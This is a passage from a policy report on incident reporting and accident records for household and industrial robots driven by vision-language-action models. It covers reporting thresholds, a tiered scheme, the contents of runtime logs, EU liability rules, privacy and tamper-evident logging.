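An incident monitor run by the OECD is at the other extreme. It labelled a series of humanoid crashes in Beijing in August 2026 an incident because the robots were damaged, which *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (OECD, 2026) counted as harm to property. By that standard, every humanoid that falls and breaks would count. However, the monitor finds its cases in news coverage, so it would miss nearly everything that happens in private homes.

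### What it would cost to report every safety stop

The simplest way to include near misses would be to report every time a safety controller stops a robot. If a fleet of 10,000 robots has one safety stop per robot per day, that means

10,000 × 1 × 365 = 3.65 million reports a year.

If each report took the two hours that NHTSA allows for a crash report, reporting would take 7.3 million hours. At the agency's average labour cost of about $125 an hour, that would cost roughly $910 million, or $91,000 per robot, which is more than four times the $20,000 price of the NEO home humanoid.

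Robots could file the reports automatically at almost no cost, but someone would still have to interpret them. Spending one minute on each report from this fleet alone would take about 30 full-time staff, and the FDA's entire unit of AI specialists had only about 40 people. Software could do most of the reading, but then the maker might as well run it and send the regulator the results.

The maker could report aggregate rates, such as stops per 1,000 operating hours for each model version. Twelve monthly reports would then replace 3.65 million individual ones. Aggregate rates show how common stops are, but they don't identify the serious ones, such as a stop when the arm was about to hit a child.

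Random sampling preserves some of the detail. A sample of one stop in 1,000 would produce 3,650 reports a year, or ten a day, which is enough to learn what usually makes the robots stop, but it would be poor at finding rare dangers. If one stop in 100,000 came just before a serious injury, the fleet would have about 37 such stops a year, and the sample would have less than a 4% chance of including any of them.

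A threshold on force or distance selects the more worrying events. Suppose the maker must report a stop only if the arm was moving fast within half a metre of a person, and one stop in 1,000 meets that condition. This would also produce 3,650 reports, but they would be far more useful. However, a robot that fails to detect a person can't measure the distance to them, so the most dangerous perception failures might never meet the threshold. A force threshold would miss burns from a light touch. Reports from teleoperators, users and bystanders would have to cover these cases.

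The fourth alternative is to report a change in the rate. If there are 10,000 stops on an average day and the stops are independent, the daily total would usually fall within about 200 of the average. A rise of 3% would therefore be statistically detectable, but it might only be because more families were at home for a holiday. So a rule would need a minimum size of change, such as 25%, as well as a test of statistical significance.

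This trigger works best if the maker releases updates in stages. Suppose 500 robots get a new VLA first. They would normally have about 500 stops a day, give or take about 45. A 25% rise would add 125, so the maker could spot it within a day or so and withhold the update from the other 9,500 robots. That range assumes stops are independent, but one robot with a loose cable may stop fifty times in an afternoon. The maker should therefore also count how many robots were affected, and compare the updated robots with those still running the old version on the same days.

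A fall in the rate of stops should also trigger a report. Stops may become rarer because the VLA has improved, or because the update made the safety controller less sensitive. A rise may mean that the controller has become more sensitive. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to report some trends, namely statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of certain incidents that are not individually serious.

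### Injuries only, or near misses too

The best argument for limiting reports to injuries is that outsiders can check whether an injury happened. A hospital admission leaves a record that the robot maker doesn't control, whereas a near miss may be recorded only in the maker's logs. Injuries are also few enough for investigators to examine properly. NHTSA chose not to collect reports of near misses involving automated cars partly because of the burden on companies.

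Reporting near misses could make robots less safe. If every safety stop counted against a company, its engineers would have a reason to make the safety controller stop the robot less often. A maker with poor sensors would also look better than a careful competitor, because it would detect fewer near misses. Near misses may also have different causes from injuries. For example, a robot that often drops towels is not necessarily likely to swing a hot pan into someone.

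These are good reasons not to rank companies by their near misses or fine them for each one, but weaker reasons to ignore near misses altogether, because serious injuries are too rare to give much warning.

Suppose 10,000 robots each work eight hours a day and cause one serious injury per million hours of operation. The fleet would normally have one serious injury every 12 or 13 days. If an update made the robots ten times as dangerous, there would be 0.8 serious injuries a day, and a regulator might notice a pattern within about five days, after three or four people had been hurt.

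Near misses could reveal the problem sooner. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm, or at least 82 harmless incidents for every major one. If robots had the same ratio, the fleet would normally have about seven near misses a day, and about 66 after the update. The maker could notice the increase on the first day, possibly before anyone was seriously hurt.

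This calculation assumes that near misses and serious injuries rise together. Wei and Heim cite evidence that reducing near misses can also reduce harm, and another estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. But no comparable figures exist for robots that run on foundation models, and the ratio probably varies with the task. A robot that folds towels could have thousands of near misses for every serious injury, while one that carries boiling water might have only a few.

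A reasonable compromise is to require individual reports only for near misses that could have caused serious injury and to count the rest. This would still require judgement, but it would avoid individual reports on trivial events such as dropped towels.

### Duties, recipients and publication

Choosing which events to report is only part of designing a reporting system. Wei and Heim compare systems along seven dimensions, drawing on nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

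| Dimension | Choices | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Few systems pursue both, because the goals favour opposite designs |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, staff, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Doctors, laboratories, poison centres and farm workers all report pesticide harm |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | US agencies have at least 45 separate cybersecurity reporting requirements |
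| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Nuclear power and aviation collect reports at several of these stages |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates mostly cover severe harm |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Aviation removes reporters' identities |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Countries filter nuclear incidents before passing on the important ones |

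Aviation has the most admired voluntary reporting system. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone.

Rail companies had a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example, because developers compete fiercely, rarely share technical details and have almost no unions to help run such programmes. Robot makers have the same problems. A voluntary system could collect useful accounts from individual teleoperators and technicians, but it would be unwise to depend on it for reports of serious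 injuries.

Mandatory reporting works better when the trigger is precise. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. But some state laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. An exemption for teleoperated movements could create a similar loophole for robots, because a company might avoid reporting incidents by putting a remote operator nominally in charge at difficult moments.

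Whether a report should go to a regulator or a neutral body depends on its purpose. A regulator can order a recall, so it should hear about serious injuries. But people are more candid with a body that can't fine them. Regulators may also be reluctant to invite reports that could make their own oversight look bad. Companies cooperate with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can't regulate anyone, partly because they want access to its findings.

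Ordinary users are unlikely to know which body to contact. In a European Commission poll that the paper cites, consumers who had problems with a product reported them to the seller or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26%, and to a government agency 10%. Shops and rental companies should therefore have to pass on what they hear about dangerous robots. A single contact point would also help, like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of events as different as pollution and railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency.

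Confidentiality makes people more willing to report. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts couldn't obtain them. But complete anonymity prevents investigators from asking follow-up questions, and keeping a company's reports secret can leave other users of the same model unaware of a danger. A sensible policy would protect the names of individual reporters but publish the event, the robot and the model version. Because attackers could use the details of a hijack, those should stay confidential until the maker has fixed the flaw.

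Wei and Heim warn that publication may also lead companies that fear lawsuits to write down less. The duty to keep evidence should therefore apply whether or not an event turns out to be reportable.

### A tiered scheme

The scheme below draws on the comparison above, but no existing law or proposal contains it. Its deadlines and percentages are judgements that a regulator would need to test.

| Tier | Events | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
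|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Death, hospital treatment, or an intruder controlling the robot | Employer or maker, to the workplace or product regulator; for hijacks, also to a cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
| Serious potential | Forceful unintended contact with a person, or any movement that could have caused serious injury, even if someone or something stopped it | Business using the robot, to the maker; maker, to the product regulator | One day to the maker; ten days to the regulator |
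| Fleet rates | Stops, takeovers, drops and unexpected contacts, per 1,000 hours and by model version | Maker, to the product regulator | Monthly, or within three days if a rate changes by 25% after an update |
| Voluntary | Anything else that seems dangerous | Anyone, to a neutral body | None |

The injured worker and the hijack belong in the urgent tier. "Hospital treatment" is deliberately broader than OSHA's criterion of formal admission. The kick in Urumqi belongs in the serious-potential tier, or in the urgent one if the boy went to hospital. Because the test is forceful contact, nobody has to decide whether the robot malfunctioned or the operator made a mistake.

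The halted movement and the teleoperator's intervention need individual reports only if they could otherwise have ended in serious injury. A dropped spoon would only be counted in the monthly total, but a pan of boiling oil that lands beside someone would need its own report. The rise in emergency stops would be reported to the regulator within three days, even if nobody could yet explain it.

At the injury rates assumed earlier, the fleet of 10,000 robots would produce about 30 reports of serious injuries and 2,400 of serious near misses a year, plus some for minor injuries treated in hospital. If each report took two hours, they would occupy two or three people, which a company with 10,000 robots could afford. A start-up with 50 robots would have about a dozen near misses to report a year, although the monthly statistics would be a proportionally larger burden.

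The scheme's weakest point is the phrase "could have caused serious injury". The maker would apply it to its own logs and might decide, in good faith or out of self-interest, that most events were harmless. Random audits would be of limited help. If an auditor checked 1,000 of the year's 3.65 million stops and found none misclassified, as many as 0.3% of all stops, or about 11,000, could still be misclassified. Auditors would do better to focus on stops with a person nearby and on events that users had complained about.

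Companies could also manipulate the rates. An update that changed what the software counts as a stop could hide a rise or create a false one, so the maker would have to keep the definition fixed or count stops under both definitions for a while. The 25% threshold is also unsuitable for rare events. If a robot's most dangerous movement normally happened once a month across the fleet, two the next month would be a 100% rise but could easily be chance.

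Incidents in homes are even harder to capture. Families have no duty to report under this scheme, and it would be unreasonable to fine parents for not reporting a robot's near miss. The maker would depend on data from the robot, but some owners will keep their robots offline or refuse to share images from their kitchens. Counts of stops and contacts reveal much less about a household than video does, so makers could reasonably collect those by default. For the rest, regulators would have to rely on complaints. In several of the Chinese cases, people complained only after a child had been hurt.

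## What the record must contain

Once someone has reported the burn from the hot pan, investigators depend on the data that the robot and the companies behind it have saved. None of the laws or draft standards described so far would require a maker to save everything investigators need. The record below contains what they would need for this accident. The accident and the record are fictional, but a maker could collect every entry with ordinary equipment.

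### What the robot was running

The record starts with a fingerprint of the model's weights. A program called a hash function computes this short code, typically 64 characters long, from the whole weights file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to build a second file with the same code. The fingerprint is more reliable than a version name such as "Home 4.2" because it changes whenever the weights do, while someone has to remember to update the name. A maker can publish the fingerprint without giving away a trade secret, since it reveals nothing useful about the weights.

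A fingerprint shows whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ. Makers often store a model's weights at lower precision to fit the robot's processor, and this changes the fingerprint even if the robot behaves almost the same. The robot should therefore compute the fingerprint from the file it loads, and the maker should keep a list that links each fingerprint to the developer's original file.

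| Provenance field | Entry for the pan accident | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprint | 9f2c…41ab, computed at start-up that morning | Whether other robots ran exactly the same model |
| Base model | A supplier's VLA, version 2.1 | Whether other makers' robots could share the fault |
| Fine-tuning data and dates | 140 new recordings of people clearing cold plates; training ended five days before the burn | Whether the training covered hot objects and people nearby |
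| Adapter | "Table clearing", version 7, with its own fingerprint | Which part of the model changed |
| Prompts | Standing prompt: "Work briskly and avoid unnecessary questions" | Whether the maker's instructions discouraged the robot from asking about the pan |
| Calibration | Cameras checked 40 days earlier; conversion file 12 | Whether the robot located objects correctly and moved the intended distance |
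| Firmware | Arm controllers, version 5.3 | Whether the software closest to the motors had changed |
| Safety-controller settings | Stop above 100 newtons; no more than 1 metre per second near people; no rule about heat | What the protection was supposed to do |
| Update history | New adapter at 2:10 a.m. the day before; no other change for three weeks | What changed shortly before the accident |

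An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a maker trains without changing the base model. If the robot stores the two separately, an adapter update the day before an incident leaves the base model's fingerprint unchanged, so a record with only that fingerprint would not show the update.

The fine-tuning data may be small enough to inspect by hand. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the work needed to run a model on a new robot, notes that OpenVLA's developers adapted the model to one type of arm with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. In the pan example, an investigator could watch all 140 recordings in a day or two and see whether any included a hot pan.

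The base model's history is harder to obtain, because another company may have trained it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a template for a "safety card" for openly available models. Developers would state how they expect others to use the model, how much of its training data came from upstream sources, and how they trained it to behave safely. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) lists accessible documentation of training and fine-tuning data among its criteria for industrial use. A robot maker should keep copies of these documents from when it adopted the model, since the developer may later revise them.

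The update history should include physical and network changes as well as software updates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists replaced sensors, new tools, heavier loads and network changes among the events that can invalidate earlier evidence of safety. For example, the history should show if a technician fitted a new gripper the week before the incident.

### The seconds around the contact

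Times in the next table run from the moment the pan touched the hand.

| Time | Runtime record |
|---|---|
| −9.0 s | The user says "Clear the table." Nobody mentions the heat. |
| −2.3 s | The gripper closes on the pan. The VLA is in control and no remote operator is connected. |
| −0.70 s | The cameras take the images for the next action chunk. The hand is on the table, already in the pan's path. |
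| −0.38 s | The VLA finishes the chunk. |
| −0.36 s | The arm starts the chunk. |
| −0.36 to 0 s | The executed commands match the proposed ones. The gripper stays within 2 millimetres of the commanded path and moves at 0.8 metres per second. |
| 0 s | The force at the gripper rises by 6 newtons. The safety controller doesn't intervene. |
| +0.4 s | The person pulls the hand away. |
| +0.4 to +5 s | The arm carries on and puts the pan in the sink. The software logs a success. |
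| +7 s | The user says "Stop" and the robot stops. |

With this record, investigators can rule out a worn joint, because the arm followed its commands. The images were 0.34 seconds old when the arm started the chunk, but they already showed the hand in the way, so the delay wasn't decisive. The VLA produced a path through the visible hand, and the safety controller had no rule that could have prevented the burn. To find out whether the update was responsible, investigators would still have to run the old and new versions on the same images.

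The record includes both proposed and executed actions because other software often sits between the VLA and the motors and may smooth, slow or reject a movement. The recording continues until the robot has stopped at the user's request. In this case, the data from after the injury show that the arm didn't press the pan against the hand again, and that the robot continued for seven seconds without reacting.

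All of this depends on synchronised clocks. The cameras and the arm may run on separate clocks, and at 0.8 metres per second an error of a tenth of a second would misplace the pan by 8 centimetres. Locating the pan to within a centimetre requires the clocks to match to within about 12 milliseconds.

### When one field is missing

Suppose the recorder stamps each image when it writes the image to disk, half a second after the camera took it. The picture of the hand in the pan's path is then stamped −0.20 seconds instead of −0.70. Since the VLA finished its chunk at −0.38 seconds, the picture appears to come too late to have influenced the movement. The maker could argue in good faith that the person reached in at the last moment, and nobody could refute it from the log. It would also be unclear what to fix, because a faster computer helps if pictures reach the model late but not if the model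 fails to react to hands.

Other missing fields leave similar doubts.

| Missing field | Explanations that investigators can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| Images as the VLA received them | The VLA planned a path through a visible hand, or the camera feed had frozen before the hand appeared |
| Executed commands | The VLA proposed the swing, or other software altered a safe proposal |
| Measured joint positions | The commands led into the hand, or a worn joint carried the pan there |
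| Who was in control | The VLA moved the arm, or a remote operator did |
| Adapter fingerprint | The new adapter caused the swing, or it had failed to install and the old one was still running |
| Safety-controller settings | The controller worked as configured, or it should have stopped the arm and failed |
| Data after contact | One brief touch caused the burn, or the arm hit the hand again |

Of these gaps, the missing images and their timing matter most because nobody can reconstruct them. Investigators can examine a joint for wear months later, and a remote operator's employer may have its own records.

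### Two published lists

The list in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* closely matches the runtime half of this record. It includes system and model versions, hardware configuration, the active task, relevant observations, proposed and executed actions, authorisation decisions, interventions, timing and outcome. It doesn't name prompts, fine-tuning data or contact forces, though a broad reading of "configuration" and "observations" could include them.

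Adding authorisation decisions to the pan record would show whether any software checked that the robot was allowed to carry a hot object with a person at the table, and the result of that check. The survey also calls for more detail about handovers than a field for who was in control. Makers would record when control changed, what information the new controller received, and whether that person or program took over. These details would distinguish an operator who accepted control but received no warning about the heat from one who ignored a warning.

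Domae and colleagues designed their list for research papers that move a model from one robot to another. It has 11 items:

- the source robot and setting, the target robot, and what the two share;
- the components that researchers changed, the data they collected on the target robot, and how they updated the model;
- calibration and setup, and the hours, resets and reruns on the real robot;
- safety stops, interventions and recoveries;
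- the final evaluation and the causes of failures.

Most of these belong in the provenance half of the record, including two that the pan example left out. The final evaluation would show how the new version performed before release, and the count of interventions would show whether the maker had any warning. If testers had to stop the arm six times in 200 trials with people nearby, that would suggest the burn was foreseeable.

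Researchers rarely publish that count. Domae and colleagues applied their list to nine groups of well-known methods. For seven groups, they could not find counts of safety stops, interventions and recoveries in the papers or public supplements. For three, they could not find enough detail about setup or calibration. The developers may well have these figures in their files, but a robot maker that downloads an open model can't rely on that.

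The survey also sorts failures into four groups: misunderstanding the scene or instruction, mismatched data and interfaces, poor correspondence between robot bodies, and faulty execution on the target robot. Each failure gets a primary cause and, where appropriate, a secondary one, which suits accidents with several causes. But the groups are too narrow for an incident form because a remote operator's mistake fits none of them.

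### How much space the data take

Suppose the robot has three colour cameras that each take 30 images a second at 640 by 480 pixels, with one byte for each of the three colours. The raw video amounts to

3 × 640 × 480 × 3 × 30 ≈ 83 million bytes a second (83 MB/s).

That is about 2.5 gigabytes (GB) in 30 seconds and 7.2 terabytes (TB) in a day. Ordinary video compression at 4 megabits per second per camera reduces the rate to 1.5 MB/s.

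The other data are small by comparison. Saving four eight-byte numbers for each of 16 motors, 200 times a second, adds 0.10 MB/s. Saving one action chunk a second, with 50 steps for 16 motors, adds less than 0.01 MB/s. The total is about 1.6 MB/s, or 48 MB for 30 seconds and 139 GB for a full day. These figures leave out sound, which takes little space, and depth camera data, which takes a lot.

A 512 GB drive would hold more than three and a half days of continuous recording. If the robot records only while it is working, for four hours a day, the same drive would last about three weeks. The user could therefore press a "save" button the morning after a burn, so the recorder doesn't have to detect the burn when it happens. But uploading everything would need about 13 megabits per second while the robot is recording, so the robot should store the data itself and upload only the parts someone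 has asked it to save.

Compression at this level discards about 98% of the raw data. The lost detail could include faint steam above the pan or the edge of a fast-moving hand. Replay also becomes less reliable, because the VLA would receive slightly different images than it did originally.

Compressing video also smooths away the camera's random noise, so a working camera pointed at a still scene can look the same as a frozen feed. Before compression, the working camera's pixel values differ slightly from image to image, while a frozen feed repeats them exactly.

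Solving both problems takes little storage. Many VLAs use only one set of images for each action chunk. Three uncompressed images take about 2.8 MB, so at one chunk a second, the maker could keep 30 seconds of exact inputs in about 83 MB. To detect a frozen feed, the robot can compute a fingerprint of every raw image before compressing it. At 32 bytes per image, the fingerprints take less than 3 kilobytes a second, and a run of identical fingerprints means the feed froze.

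### Whether EU liability law encourages companies to keep records

Since storage is cheap, companies may avoid keeping records mainly because the records could be used against them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes the incentives for robots placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product, so the developer of a defective VLA can be liable alongside the robot maker. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

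The injured person normally has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. To help with this, Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" if the person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. In the pan case, it might have to plot the arm's path alongside the images instead of handing over a file of joint angles.

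If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective unless the company proves otherwise. *Product Risks Today* (2025), a note by the law firm Freshfields, points out that the directive doesn't define such a failure. A missed deadline or an unreadable file might be enough, so the firm expects many defendants to disclose more than they have to.

The phrase "at the defendant's disposal" seems to reward companies that record little, because a company that never saved images has none to disclose. It is also unclear whether a company that deleted images on a routine schedule, before anyone sued, has failed to disclose them.

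Other parts of the directive make it risky to keep too little data. Under its introductory text, courts should also presume a defect if a product can't log information that the law requires it to log. This could apply to some machines once the Machinery Regulation's logging rules start in January 2027. Courts also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, which arguably includes a robot swinging a hot pan into someone's hand.

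A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. The injured person then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The introductory text gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics. A company can rebut all these presumptions, but it would struggle to do so without runtime data.

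The directive should therefore encourage companies to keep records, particularly those that might clear them. A company that suspects its robot is at fault has less incentive, since it may expect to lose with or without the images. Article 9 also applies only in court proceedings after someone has suffered damage, so it doesn't cover near misses or help a regulator warn other owners. Separate liability rules for AI might go further, but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over whether to bring them back.

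People can bring claims long after an accident. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies to consider these time limits when deciding how long to keep documents. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is very short by comparison. Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months may be too short to discover an attack that builds up gradually.

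### Who should see which data

The record needs different levels of access, similar to those Ezell and colleagues proposed for AI agents. The periods below are suggestions.

| Tier | Contents | Who has access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | What happened, when and to whom; robot model and serial number; fingerprints and version names of the planner, VLA, adapter and safety controller; base model; date of the last update; who was in control; number of robots with the same software | Regulator; the public version omits names, addresses and serial numbers | Permanently |
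| Preserved data | Commands, joint positions, forces, delays and safety interventions; prompts, calibration and settings; update history; test results | Regulator on request | One year for a near miss, ten for an injury |
| Investigators only | Unedited video and sound; training recordings; the model before and after the last update, with the means to run them | Named investigators and court experts, under supervision | As for preserved data |

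Companies would have to preserve the third tier as carefully as the second, even if nobody opens it. A court case or ongoing investigation should extend both retention periods.

The first report could be ready within a day, because a maker with good version control can look up nearly everything in it. The instruction and the injury need a short free-text description. Because narrative text can identify people, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest avoiding it and using categories broad enough that each contains many reports. That is sensible for a public database, but regulators should still receive the narrative, because Layne could identify robot deaths only by searching written descriptions.

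Preserving the data takes little storage, since ten minutes of data around an event take just under 1 GB. The fleet of 10,000 robots in the reporting scheme above would produce about 2,400 such files a year, or roughly 2.4 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

### Video from homes and trade secrets

Storing three weeks of video on a robot is a serious invasion of privacy, even if nobody watches it. A maker can reduce the risk by encrypting the recording, overwriting it automatically, and saving only the minutes around an event. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* lists encrypted logging, anonymised data and separate storage for each operator among its criteria. Blurring faces also helps, but it could hide where a person was looking, so the maker should keep a sealed original and share a blurred copy.

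Consent is more difficult when the injured person is a guest. The owner may want to delete the video, perhaps because it shows that they left the pan on the table, while the guest needs it as evidence. The robot could seal the recording for a fixed period, so that neither the owner nor the maker could delete it or open it alone. Some owners will dislike having a file in their home that they can't erase, but sealing the recording seems reasonable when someone has been hurt. It would be excessive for minor incidents, such as a dropped spoon.

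Companies can also fairly object to handing over weights and training data, which are valuable and easy to copy. Investigators rarely need to take them away. They can bring the recorded images to the maker's premises, check that the weights match the fingerprint in the first report, watch the model run on the images and leave with the results. Under the EU directive, courts can restrict access to documents, close hearings to most people or allow only redacted copies. Freshfields suggests that a court could examine evidence without showing it to the opposing party, though the injured person would then find it hard to challenge that evidence.

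Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a competitor or attacker could deliberately cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information in its report. A short first report gives such an attacker little to gain.

### Protecting the record from its owner

The robot maker usually controls the log, and it may also be the company with the most to lose. A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each new entry gets a code that depends on the entry and on the code before it:

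*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous code and *H* is the hash function. If someone later changes the force reading in entry 100, code 100 and every code after it will change.

*Traceable World State* (2026), which presents a prototype for recording and replaying a robot's state, describes a gap in this protection. Anyone who can replace the whole log and every saved copy of its codes can compute a new, consistent chain. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold a code, a signature or a timestamp from before the change. The robot could send its latest code to an independent body every minute, which would take about 46 kilobytes a day and reveal nothing about the home. If the maker rewrote the log the next morning, the new codes wouldn't match the ones already sent.

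A digital signature shows which device produced a log entry, but a maker that controls the signing key can also sign false entries. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log signed this way to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself. People trust a flight recorder because someone other than the airline builds and seals it, and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding a protected chip that measures which software is running. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the measurement. For a robot, this could confirm that the VLA in memory was the one whose fingerprint appears in the report.

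*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) considers tamper-evident logs essential, because without them nobody can trace a dangerous movement to an instruction, a plan, a sensor or interference on the network. But signing a log doesn't ensure that the sensor data in it is accurate. The paper describes an attack in which a device on the cable between a camera and the processor alters images before any software receives them, so a signed log would preserve the false images.

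If the logs exist only on a company's servers, investigators may not get them, because the company can delay, refuse or go bankrupt. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that investigators without full access often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation. The robot should keep its own copy of the logs, and the maker should deposit another with an independent custodian within a day or so of a serious injury. If a planner runs on a different company's servers, that company would also have to preserve its logs.

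### Models that the company has retired

A maker that releases a new VLA every week may have replaced the version involved in an accident many times before an investigation starts. Keeping the old versions takes little storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so ten years of weekly releases would need 7.3 TB, or far less if most updates change only a small adapter.

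For a replay, the maker must also keep the surrounding software, the conversion file and a note of the processor. The original processor may be hard to find after ten years, so it is sensible to run the model on the recorded images soon after the accident and save its outputs. Later investigators can then compare these with their own results.

Large planners are harder to keep running. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 TB, which its developer can easily store, but running the model takes many expensive processors. The developer is unlikely to keep every retired version available to customers, but it could archive the weights and run the model again for a serious investigation.

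### Component inventories and the state of the tools

When investigators find a fault in a base model, every maker that used the model needs to know which of its robots are affected. Makers can find them with a component inventory, a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. An AI inventory also lists models and datasets. In the pan example, it would list the supplier's VLA, the adapter, the fine-tuning recordings and the safety controller's software, each with a fingerprint.

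An inventory lists what a company installed, which may differ from what was running, and it goes out of date with the next update. The robot should therefore produce a new inventory after every change and check it against the files it loads. An inventory also can't show whether two harmless components become dangerous when combined.

The building blocks for such a record already exist. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents that saves each run as a folder of files and exports a signed bundle for auditors. The recorder uses existing standards, including RFC 3161 for trusted timestamps and CycloneDX for component inventories. But it is designed for software agents, whose logs consist mainly of prompts, model calls and files. To cover robots, it would need additions for synchronised video and joint data.

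The tools for robots are less mature. In its developers' tests, the *Traceable World State* prototype replayed operations in order and rejected outdated changes. However, it allows only one program to write to the log and doesn't cover encryption or recovery from a crash during the final write. A real robot has many programs producing data at once, and an accident may cut the power while the robot is saving the most important entry. No published test appears to have combined signed logs, component inventories and synchronised recordings on a VLA-driven robot in everyday use.
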